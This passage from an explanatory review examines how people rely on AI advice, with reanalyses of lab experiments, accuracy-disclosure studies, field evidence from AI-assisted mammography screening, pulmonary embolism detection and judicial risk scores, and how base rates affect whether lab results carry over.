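| 20 blurred images | 17 | 3 |
| 18 clear images | 7 | 11 |

Both are right on another 56 cases, and each right answer earns one point. The framework compares four scores:

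- The baseline is 80, from always following the model, which is the better of the two.
- The benchmark is 84, from following the model on blurred images and the person on clear ones.
- The actual person accepted the model's answer 16 times, 12 of them rightly, and scored 78.
- A rational decision-maker who also had to accept exactly 16 times would do so only on blurred images and score 81.2 on average.

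The person is six points below the benchmark. Of these, 2.8 come from accepting advice too seldom (16 times instead of 20), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 3.2 come from accepting it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Discrimination here means telling good advice from bad, which differs from its meaning in d'. To compare studies, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here four points.

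A person with a large reliance loss may need to learn how accurate the model is overall, while one with a large discrimination loss needs help recognising cases where the model tends to fail. Guo and colleagues admit that, in practice, trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

The example also illustrates their objection to the usual definition of good reliance as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The rational decision-maker accepts wrong advice on three blurred images and rejects right advice on seven clear ones. Under that definition, these are three cases of overreliance and seven of underreliance, although nobody could have done better with the information available. The definition also makes no distinction between cases where the person and the model were about equally likely to be right and cases where one was far more likely to be right.

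Guo and colleagues add that the usual definition can lead to contradictory conclusions. If people with a model do better than people alone but worse than the model alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who use the definition to classify errors often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people relied on the model too much.

### Three experiments reanalysed

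In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from a model. A reanalysis found that the model was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would gain very little from consulting both. The experiment therefore could not have shown people and the model together doing much better than the model alone, whatever explanations the participants saw. Participants who were told the model's accuracy had similar reliance losses to those who were shown a heatmap of important words, but those who knew the accuracy were better at choosing when to accept the advice.

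Bansal and colleagues had tested explanations on questions from the US law school admission test and suspected that the explanations made people rely too much on the model. Participants accepted the model's answers at a higher rate than the benchmark, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept.

The third reanalysis covers Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on predicting rearrest, where accuracy was almost the same whether people saw the risk score immediately or after making their own prediction. But the two groups had different baselines and benchmarks, and relative to these, the people who predicted first did better. They had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. This result is less certain than the others because the framework requires unaided predictions, and the group that saw the score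 immediately made none for these cases.

The benchmark is also hard to estimate. In the example it relies on knowing that blurred images favour the model, but real cases, such as a particular review or defendant, are often unique. A calculation that treats each case as its own category effectively uses the answers in advance, which in the example would raise the benchmark from 84 to 94, the number of cases on which at least one of the two was right. Guo and colleagues object to this standard of hindsight. They call it an upper bound and use it for their main results, but they also grouped similar cases to get a lower bound, and report that their conclusions held.

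### What simple measures can still show

Simple measures don't require a payoff or a model of what an ideal person would have done. The crudest is how often people's final answers agree with the AI's, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this doesn't isolate reliance. Raees and Papangelis add that people who follow every suggestion from an accurate system may perform well without exercising any judgement.

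Looking only at cases where people disagree with the AI isolates reliance. Berger and colleagues did this even for experiments in which participants gave no first answer. For each case, they measured the share of an unaided control group that disagreed with the AI, then calculated how much of that disagreement disappeared among people who saw its advice. They still split the results by whether the AI was right, as do the RAIR and RSR ratios that von Felten and colleagues used.

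That split is easier to defend in a randomised comparison. If two groups judge the same cases with the same advice, both face the same limits on what they could have known, so a difference between them reflects how they used the advice. The split also records outcomes, which matter in themselves because a patient with a missed cancer suffers even if the radiologist made a reasonable decision given the available information.

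Simple counts can distinguish more reliance from better reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from a model that combined several kinds of input and was right in 75% of trials by design. If people follow a share x of the right advice and override a share y of the wrong advice, their accuracy is 0.75x + 0.25y. Accuracy rose from 61.8% when people saw only the overall advice to 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each input and explanations. It rose because people followed the model more often, and they became no better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice.

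The same change in reliance can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the model is wrong in the experiment. Suppose people follow all advice ten percentage points more often. Their accuracy rises by ten points on cases the model gets right (x) and falls by ten on cases it gets wrong (y). Overall accuracy then rises by five points if the model is right 75% of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls by five if it is right 25% of the time. An experiment that oversamples model errors can therefore make a change that helps at the model's usual error rate look useless or harmful.

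### The accuracy figure that participants see

Researchers and developers also show accuracy figures to users, who adjust their behaviour in response. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. After giving an answer, each worker saw a model's prediction and could switch to it. The researchers told some workers nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. They had built a model with each of these accuracies and chosen 40 dates on which all four models made the same predictions.

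Workers told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the rest. Halfway through, everyone learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80%. The stated accuracy still affected switching after this feedback, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation, compared with about 6% before. A bonus of ten cents per right answer made no significant difference.

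In a second experiment, the feedback showed that the model had been right either 55% or 100% of the time. Whether people had been told the model was 60% or 90% accurate no longer made a significant difference to their behaviour after they saw the 55% result, but it did after the 100% result. In a third experiment, where the stated accuracies were further apart, at 50% and 90%, the stated figure had an effect even after poor results. The performance people saw mattered whichever figure they had been told. An exploratory analysis suggests that people compared the model's results with their own and trusted it more if it had done better, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

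Disclosing a model's accuracy seems to help most when the model is worse than people expect. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) had participants read transcripts of an old television game show and work out which of three contestants was telling the truth. Participants could then switch to the guess of an AI that was right on 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts. Those who had the worst AI and were not told its accuracy ended up with fewer right answers than they had given alone, and disclosure prevented this decline. Those who had the best AI improved by about the same amount whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this pattern to people assuming that an AI would be fairly good when its accuracy was undisclosed. Each AI came with its own five transcripts, so the study shows the effect of disclosure more clearly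 than it shows differences between the AIs.

In a simulated market that contained some low-quality AI systems, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) also found that disclosing even partial information about quality could improve people's choices of which systems to use.

Telling people how accurate a good model is doesn't guarantee that they will use it well, though. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had historically been right about 76% of the time. Their own accuracy was 37.0% before they saw its answer and only 49.8% afterwards. If the AI did about as well on these questions as it had before, accepting every answer would have raised their accuracy to about 76%. Judging by the test statistics, the study had about 27 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

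All these studies tested how people respond to one overall accuracy percentage. When classes are unbalanced, that percentage does not show how reliable the model's positive or negative answers are. For the model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, accuracy rises from 85% in a balanced set to 90% at a base rate of 1%, while PPV falls from 89% to 7.5%. A developer could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy for the clinic. If users respond as the speed-dating workers did, the higher figure would, if anything, make them more willing to follow the model's flags, even though those flags are far less reliable there.

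People distinguish between kinds of error when they have the figures. Yin and colleagues cite a survey by Kay and colleagues in which users judging whether a classifier was good enough generally gave more weight to its sensitivity than to its PPV, by an amount that varied with the application. People can't weigh the two separately if they see only a single accuracy figure. In the clinic with a 1% base rate, they would need to know that the model flags 107 of every 1,000 patients, eight of whom have the disease, and that two of the 893 it leaves unflagged also have it.

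## Which laboratory findings have held up in deployment?

Only some laboratory findings have held up in deployment. Radiologists seem to miss a larger share of cancers where cancer is rare, and current AI has helped screening programmes find more cancers, as reader studies suggested it would. But the gains that early studies reported from computer-aided detection did not appear in practice, and risk scores have not clearly improved judges' decisions. Findings about reliance are the hardest to check, because field data usually show what people did with a model's advice but not what happened in the cases they dismissed.

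### A gain that disappeared

The best-documented failure is the older computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003) is a typical early reader study. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms that screening radiologists in Florence had reported as negative, including 31 from women who developed cancer within two years. They read them first without the software and then, one or two weeks later, with printouts of its marks. With the marks, they detected 42% of the cancers, up from 32%, and recalled 24% of the healthy women, up from 17%.

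Much of the gain came from the scoring rule. The makers intended CAD only to add findings, so the researchers kept every recall from the first session, whatever the radiologist decided in the second. The software failed to mark 16 of the cancers. Radiologists reported suspicion in 77 of 304 readings of these cancers when they worked alone, but in only 31 with the printouts. The scoring did not count this loss. If it had, sensitivity with CAD would have been at most 34%. Ciatto and colleagues expected CAD to raise sensitivity in ordinary screening by only about 0.9 percentage points, because most cancers found between screenings had left little or no trace on the earlier mammogram.

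By 2008, radiologists were using computer-aided detection (CAD) on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared radiologists' accuracy in practice on 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. About 0.5% of examinations were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with or without CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it.

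The base rate helps explain the difference. In the Florence set, about one mark in 20 pointed to a cancer. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by a fifth in ordinary screening, it would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

Some radiologists may have done worse with computer-aided detection (CAD). Among the 107 who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83% with CAD and 90% without. This fits the laboratory finding that people overlook cancers the software leaves unmarked. But the result comes from a subgroup, and nobody randomised the use of CAD, so differences between facilities could have contributed.

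### More cancers found with current AI

Current systems learn from large sets of images and are much more accurate than the CAD of the 2000s. Three recent studies report that screening programmes found more cancers when using these systems.

| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany | GEMINI, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Live extra review by AI, with other uses simulated |
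| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 | 10,889 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 without AI | 5.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 with AI | 6.4 | 6.7 | 10.7 |

The MASAI trial provides the strongest evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports its final results. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, assigned the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring mammograms. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

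The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, a rate ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This result is good evidence that AI did not make screening much worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had about 75 more of these but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here means cancers found at screening as a share of those plus interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds a cancer that would otherwise have stayed hidden beyond the follow-up period. Some such cancers would have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra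 cancers were a real benefit, since most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), was much larger but less controlled, because its 119 radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI. The conclusion depends on the adjustment for those choices. In the raw data, radiologists recalled more women when they used AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), and a slightly smaller share of the recalled women had cancer (14.5% against 15.6%). After adjustment for the readers and the AI's own prediction, recalls were about equal (37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without), and the share of recalled women who had cancer was higher with AI (17.9% against 14.9%). The adjustment is reasonable, and a check with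 a sham intervention found almost no effect, as it should have.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study, in which radiologists took a second look at women whom the AI had flagged but routine double reading had cleared. The extra review found 11 more cancers. The researchers also estimated that AI could replace some second readings, cutting the workload by up to 31% with no increase in recalls. This estimate comes from a simulation that assumes radiologists would read the same way if they knew an AI was the only other reader.

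The 2026 meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* is less favourable. Across 13 studies and about a million examinations, programmes with AI found 1.01 times as many cancers as those without (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). Its literature search ended in January 2024, so it does not include PRAIM, GEMINI or the final MASAI results. Only two of its studies were prospective, and most of the others simulated AI on old records. Such simulations can underestimate the benefit because the women whom only the AI would have flagged were never recalled.

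None of these results isolates how people respond to advice. In MASAI, a radiologist who opened a high-risk mammogram knew that cancer was more likely than usual and that a colleague would also read it. That knowledge and the way the AI divided the work may explain the additional cancers detected as much as the marks on the images do.

### Flags that only the AI raised

Reliance is easier to see where the AI and the radiologists disagree. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram separately, and a flag from any of them sent it to a group of radiologists, who decided whether to recall the woman. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, counted what happened to each kind of flag among 54,991 women:

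| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 |

The group was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by a single radiologist as one flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women it recalled, cancer was far more common in those flagged only by the AI. Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, takes this as a sign that radiologists trust one another more than they trust the software.

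That may be true, but these averages can't prove it. Suppose the group recalled every woman whose chance of cancer seemed to be above 3%, whoever had flagged her. The AI might have flagged many obvious false alarms and a few very suspicious images, while the radiologists flagged mostly borderline ones. The group would then recall few of the women the AI flagged and find cancer in a large share of those it recalled, even though it applied the same standard to both sets of flags.

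If the group applied the same standard to flags from the AI and from a single radiologist, the 1,800 women it did not recall after an AI-only flag should have a lower average risk than the 3.4% found among women recalled after a single radiologist's flag. If follow-up found more than about 60 cancers among the 1,800, that would suggest the group had held the AI's flags to a stricter standard, but a smaller number would not settle the question.

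The programme benefited despite underreliance, so outcomes can improve even when people ignore much of the advice that would have helped. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the AI detected 261 cancers, while two radiologists detected 250.

Two other programmes, GEMINI and one in Hungary, had radiologists review the AI's flags after routine reading had cleared the women. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes the Hungarian programme.

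| | Sweden | UK | Hungary, live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags that the radiologists had not raised or had cleared | 1,886 | 1,345 | 1,186 |
| Recalled after review | 4.6% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Cancers found | 19 | 11 | 11 |
| Known cancers per 100 flags | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The figures are very similar, even though the countries used different reading arrangements and the Swedish study used a different AI. Reviewers dismissed about 95% of the flags, and roughly one flag in 100 led to a cancer diagnosis. UK reviewers usually had a specific reason for dismissing a flag. Earlier mammograms showed no notable change for 54% of the dismissed flags, and the marked area looked benign for another 30%.

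GEMINI's field result is compatible with the finding from Wolfe's laboratory that a simulated second reader made observers less accurate when 10% of cases were positive. The extra review in GEMINI prevented 11 misses but caused 44 false recalls, a net increase of 33 errors, so it would look like a failure by the same measure. It was still worthwhile for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than four times as bad as a needless recall.

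People also seem to act on alerts more often when more of the alerts are right, as alarm research predicts. In the German PRAIM study, the AI alerted radiologists only when they had cleared a mammogram it rated as highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis and 24% to a recall, compared with about 1% and 4% in the other programmes. The comparison is rough, because PRAIM's alerts appeared after one radiologist's reading rather than two. But its alerts still seem to have been better, since 38% of the women recalled because of them had cancer, against 20% to 23% elsewhere.

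A stricter threshold might have the same effect in other programmes. In a simulation with the Hungarian data, raising the threshold reduced flags from 1,186 to 457, and 10 of the 11 cancers were still detected.

The PRAIM data may also show the opposite problem, that people miss cancers in images a model clears. The AI tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal, but radiologists in the control group didn't see the tags. In both groups, radiologists sent about 5% of these mammograms for discussion. Yet they found 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged mammograms with the AI (0.13 per 1,000), and 25 among 107,164 without it (0.23 per 1,000). The difference could easily be due to chance or to the radiologists' choice of when to use the AI. If the difference is real, radiologists using the AI missed about one more cancer per 10,000 normal-tagged mammograms, far less than the overall gain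 in detection.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these comparisons suffer from the selective labels problem. Researchers can judge whether a decision was right only if they learn the outcome, and the decision often determines whether they do. A recalled woman has further tests that show whether she has cancer, but if a woman who isn't recalled has a small tumour, it may go undetected for years.

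In Sweden, the AI flagged 1,886 women, and radiologists recalled 86 of them and found 19 cancers. If 0.5% of the other 1,800 women also had cancer, the radiologists missed nine cases. If 2% did, they missed 36, almost twice as many as they found. The published recall figures would be the same either way, so we can't tell from them whether the radiologists used the AI's advice well or dismissed most of its correct flags.

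In court, the missing outcomes are those of defendants who are jailed, not those who are released. A judge may learn that a released defendant was arrested again, but nobody ever learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. An undetected cancer, by contrast, usually comes to light eventually.

The problem affects the model's users as well as the researchers. Laboratory participants often learned the correct answer after every case, but a radiologist who dismisses a flag doesn't find out then whether it was correct. If the radiologist follows up only the flags on the most suspicious images, the results also won't be representative of all flags.

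Long follow-up reduces the problem, which makes MASAI's count of interval cancers valuable. GEMINI doesn't have that information yet because its three-year follow-up is incomplete. The problem is worse in retrospective studies because, as Eisemann and colleagues note, old records can't establish what further tests would have found in women flagged only by the AI.

### Overriding an AI on blood clots

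Screening studies mostly cover a short period after the AI is introduced. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists in a US hospital system for up to five years. The system uses an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on scans of patients whose doctors suspect one. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan up the queue and displays an orange alert. The data cover 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans, about half of them from before the AI was introduced. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.2% of scans, a much higher rate of positives than in breast screening.

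Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The researchers conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the percentages differ mainly because the AI gave more than eight times as many negative results as positive ones. The two kinds of disagreement were about equally common, with the AI alone reporting a clot in 1.7% of scans and the radiologist alone reporting one in 1.6%. At this base rate, even a radiologist who never looked at the AI's output would agree with a larger share of its negative results than of its positive ones.

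The change over time is more informative, and a laboratory session of a few hours could not have revealed it. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, and the rate then levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or stopped checking them carefully. The hospital may also have encouraged agreement to avoid liability for missed clots. Throughout the period, radiologists diagnosed clots in 2% to 3% of the scans that the AI had cleared, so they were evidently still examining those scans.

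The share of scans with a diagnosed clot hardly changed after the AI was deployed (10.1% before and 10.3% after), and death rates were also similar. The AI may have had no effect on diagnosis, or it may have prevented some errors and caused others, and a before-and-after comparison can't show which.

Radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's positive results. In the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none, while the one at the 95th percentile rejected about half. On average, men rejected 18% and women 12%. Years of experience made no clear difference, whereas in some laboratory studies the least experienced readers followed wrong advice most often.

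Some of the spread must be due to chance, because many radiologists saw few flags. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month and so saw about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 15% chance of rejecting each flag, about 7% of those with seven flags would still reject three or more, a rate of at least 43%. The true differences between radiologists are probably smaller than the yearly percentages suggest.

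Follow-up scans provide limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The published percentages imply that the radiologist alone had reported a clot in only about 48 of these patients, and the AI alone in about 26.

| First scan | Second scan: both see a clot | Second scan: neither does | Second scan: only the radiologist does |
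|---|---|---|---|
| Both saw a clot | 36% | – | – |
| Only the radiologist did | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| Only the AI did | 31% | 65% | – |

The radiologists were not necessarily wrong in the 54% of cases where the clot had vanished. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both seen a clot, both saw one again only 36% of the time. Patients with a diagnosed clot usually receive blood thinners, and the clot may be gone by the second scan. A clot on the second scan doesn't prove that the first reading was wrong either, since it may be new. Doctors also chose whom to scan again, presumably because something still worried them, so these patients are a poor guide to the 95% of rejected flags that had no second scan within 30 days.

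### Judges with a risk score

The experiments on reoffending used lay people. Field studies have tested what judges do with a risk score.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the introduction of risk scores in sentencing. Judges responded to the scores but systematically departed from the associated recommendations, which suggests that they had aims other than preventing reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The radiologists' agreement with the AI, by contrast, increased over time.

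Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a trial in which a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score for pretrial decisions, in randomly selected cases. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but the data were preliminary.

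Randomisation also solves part of the selective labels problem. In a hypothetical trial, a judge sees the score for only one of two otherwise similar groups of 1,000 defendants and releases 700 from each. Of those released, 100 reoffend in the group without the score and 90 in the group with it. Nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have reoffended, but the total number of potential reoffenders should be about the same in both groups. With the score, the judge must therefore have jailed about ten more potential reoffenders and ten fewer people who would not have reoffended. The score reduced errors by about 20 per 1,000 defendants, although the judge's total number of errors remains unknown.

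In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024) found that a risk score did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. They also estimated that replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions worse. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, tools usually did better than people, but those people had neither the judge's experience nor the case file. Deciding bail is also a different task from predicting any new arrest.

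The comparison with an algorithm alone is less certain than the comparison between the two groups, because the algorithm might release people whom the judge jailed, and no one observed what they would have done if released. *Triage Score* (2026) addresses this problem with a new trial of the same score in Utah. The trial's data include all the information that judges had when they decided, including the police statements that justified each arrest. This makes it more plausible to estimate what jailed defendants would have done from the behavior of similar defendants who went free. Records of release also need careful interpretation, because a person whom the judge releases may stay in jail because of another case.

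### Wrong scores and independent information

In child-welfare services, researchers had a rare chance to identify wrong advice without waiting for an outcome. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need a closer look. For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs about a family's earlier contact with child welfare, but the workers had access to the correct information in their own data systems. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises the result as better-informed decisions than the faulty scores alone would have allowed.

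In the laboratory, people were often poor at telling right advice from wrong, but they usually had only the image or description that the model had used, and sometimes less. The child-welfare workers could check the score against a separate source, as could the British reviewers, who compared a flagged mammogram with earlier ones. The child-welfare case shows that people can catch a model's errors when they have independent information and the freedom to act on it. It doesn't show that they would catch an error that the records don't reveal, such as a score that is too low for an unusual family.

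### What has transferred so far

| Laboratory finding | Evidence from practice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People miss more positives when positives are rare | Radiologists in a Boston clinic missed more of the hidden test cancers than in a laboratory session | Transferred, but prevalence may not explain the whole difference |
| Early CAD helps radiologists find more cancers | Lehman and colleagues found no gain at a base rate of 0.5% | Failed to transfer |
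| Current AI helps radiologists find more cancers | More cancers found in MASAI, PRAIM and GEMINI, at base rates of about 0.5% to 1% | Transferred, as part of a changed workflow |
| People overlook positives that a model leaves unmarked | Lower sensitivity with CAD in one subgroup, and a weak hint in PRAIM | Partly supported |
| Advice can add more errors than it removes when positives are rare | 11 extra cancers and 44 extra false recalls in GEMINI | Transferred as a count of errors, though the trade may be worthwhile |
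| People act on alerts more often when more of them are right | 24% of alerts led to recall in PRAIM, against about 4% in three programmes with less reliable flags | Supported by a rough comparison |
| Radiologists give an AI's evidence too little weight | Few recalls after AI-only flags in Sweden | Unresolved until the outcomes of dismissed flags are known |
| People check less when a system rarely fails | Rejection of AI-detected lung clots fell from 30% to 12% | Untested, because learning would look the same |
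| Tools predict reoffending better than people do | Algorithms did worse than a judge in the analysis by Ben-Michael and Imai | Failed to transfer in that trial, though the task was different |
| People struggle to tell a model's right advice from its wrong advice | Child-welfare workers could check faulty scores against correct records | May not apply where people have independent information |
| Feedback after every case corrects overestimates of risk | Courts never see the outcomes of jailed defendants | Untested |
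| The same model helps less when the base rate is lower | None of these field studies gave the same professionals one model at two base rates | Untested |

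## How can an experiment be designed so that its result carries over?

A result is most likely to carry over if participants expect positives about as often as they would at work, see realistic model errors and have similar reasons to avoid each kind of mistake. When positives are rare, meeting these conditions requires large test sets. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a set with 100 cancers needs 20,000 mammograms, which would take each reader about 167 hours at half a minute per mammogram. Most studies therefore have to include a higher share of positives than readers would see at work. Researchers can then reweight the results to the real prevalence or repeat the study at several base rates. They can also insert test cases into ordinary work.

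### Reweighting the results

To reweight a result, a researcher calculates sensitivity from the study's positives and specificity from its negatives, then takes a target prevalence from an outside source, such as a screening programme's records. The target prevalence gives the number of positives and negatives in a population of 1,000. Multiplying the positives by sensitivity gives the expected true alarms, and multiplying the negatives by one minus specificity gives the false ones. The recall rate and PPV follow from those two numbers. Weighting each decision gives the same answer:

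weight of a positive case = target prevalence / study prevalence

weight of a negative case = (1 − target prevalence) / (1 − study prevalence)

At low prevalence, the reweighted recall rate depends almost entirely on specificity. If 0.6% of cases are positive, then per 1,000 cases, a one-point change in specificity changes the number of false alarms by about ten, while a one-point change in sensitivity changes the number of positives found by 0.06.

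Reweighting can also correct for an unusual share of difficult negatives if researchers know how common such cases are in practice and weight them separately. But it can't show what readers would have decided if they had expected fewer positives.

### A double-reading study with 21% cancers

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* shows the uses and limits of reweighting. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either a commercial AI or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random for each case. The second reader saw the first reader's marks as plain boxes and could accept them, dismiss them or add others. In a random half of cases, the second reader also learned whether the first reader was the AI or a person. The researchers scored each breast separately, and about 21% of breasts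 had cancer.

| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Recall rate, reweighted to 0.6% prevalence | 20.8% | 16.8% |
| PPV, reweighted to 0.6% prevalence | 2.7% | 3.0% |

(The abstract mistakenly gives the final results of the AI-first arm as the AI's own.)

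Final decisions were worse when the AI read first, mainly because it had marked so many healthy breasts. Second readers corrected about half of the first readers' false alarms (193 of 394) and found 20 of the 52 cancers that first readers had missed. They also added 55 false alarms and dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers, all marked by the AI. After adjusting for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first, mostly because second readers were more likely to correct the AI's false alarms. Knowing who had read first also led second readers to correct errors more often, in 19.1% of cases rather than 13.6%.

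After reweighting, six of every 1,000 breasts have cancer. Readers in the AI-first arm would find 5.1 of the six and raise false alarms on about 203 of the other 994, so they would recall about 208, with a PPV of 2.5%. The same calculation gives 3.2% for the other arm. The published PPVs of 2.7% and 3.0% therefore don't quite match the published sensitivities and specificities, and they make the arms look more alike than they were.

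Neither recall rate is a believable forecast. Radiologists in the German screening programme studied by Eisemann and colleagues recalled 42 of every 1,000 women, about a quarter of the lower rate here. The rates here are also per breast, and they would be higher per woman because a programme recalls a woman if either breast looks suspicious. The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which probably lowered their specificity somewhat, and they may have become more willing to recall because cancers were so common.

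### Do comparisons between arms stay valid?

The paper defends its comparisons by arguing that both arms had the same enrichment. Equal enrichment supports the finding of a difference on these cases, but it doesn't establish how large the difference would be in screening. Two features of the design make that size even less certain.

The researchers set the AI's threshold so that its sensitivity matched the average sensitivity of the human first readers, who were reading the enriched set. If enrichment made those readers readier than usual to call a case suspicious, it also made the AI mark healthy breasts more often.

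Lower prevalence would also make a smaller share of the marks correct. Based on the first readers' error rates, about 44% of the AI's positive calls in the study were correct, compared with 59% of the radiologists'. At a prevalence of 0.6%, the AI would make about 57 false calls for each correct one, and a radiologist would make about 30. Second readers in the study already dismissed about 8% of the cancers that the AI had marked. If seeing so many false marks led them to dismiss twice that share, and nothing changed in the radiologist arm, final sensitivity with the AI would fall from 85% to 78%, and the sensitivity gap between the arms would more than double. The specificity gap might shrink, because readers would probably dismiss more false marks too.

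The best test of the general claim involves no AI. Gallas, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, took digital and film mammograms of women with dense breasts from a large screening trial and ran five laboratory studies with 20 radiologists each. They told the radiologists the prevalence. Three of the studies had mostly ordinary negatives, as in screening:

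| | Share with cancer | Sensitivity, digital / film | Specificity, digital / film | AUC, digital / film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 0.8% | 57% / 44% | 91% / 90% | 0.78 / 0.68 |
| Laboratory | 11% | 68% / 69% | 61% / 59% | 0.70 / 0.73 |
| Laboratory | 27% | 72% / 73% | 59% / 57% | 0.72 / 0.73 |
| Laboratory | 46% | 75% / 77% | 53% / 55% | 0.71 / 0.74 |

In the laboratory, the comparison between film and digital mammography hardly depended on prevalence. Film had a slightly higher AUC every time, though not significantly. None of the five laboratory studies reproduced the clear advantage that digital mammography had shown in the trial. Prevalence may not explain the difference, since the laboratory studies also used different processing software for the digital images, uncalibrated monitors and no earlier mammograms. Still, a comparison that is stable across enriched sets can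 differ from the one in practice. Results about AI advice are harder to carry over than results about film, because an AI flag becomes less trustworthy when cancer is rare and a type of image doesn't.

### Several base rates, or test cases in real work

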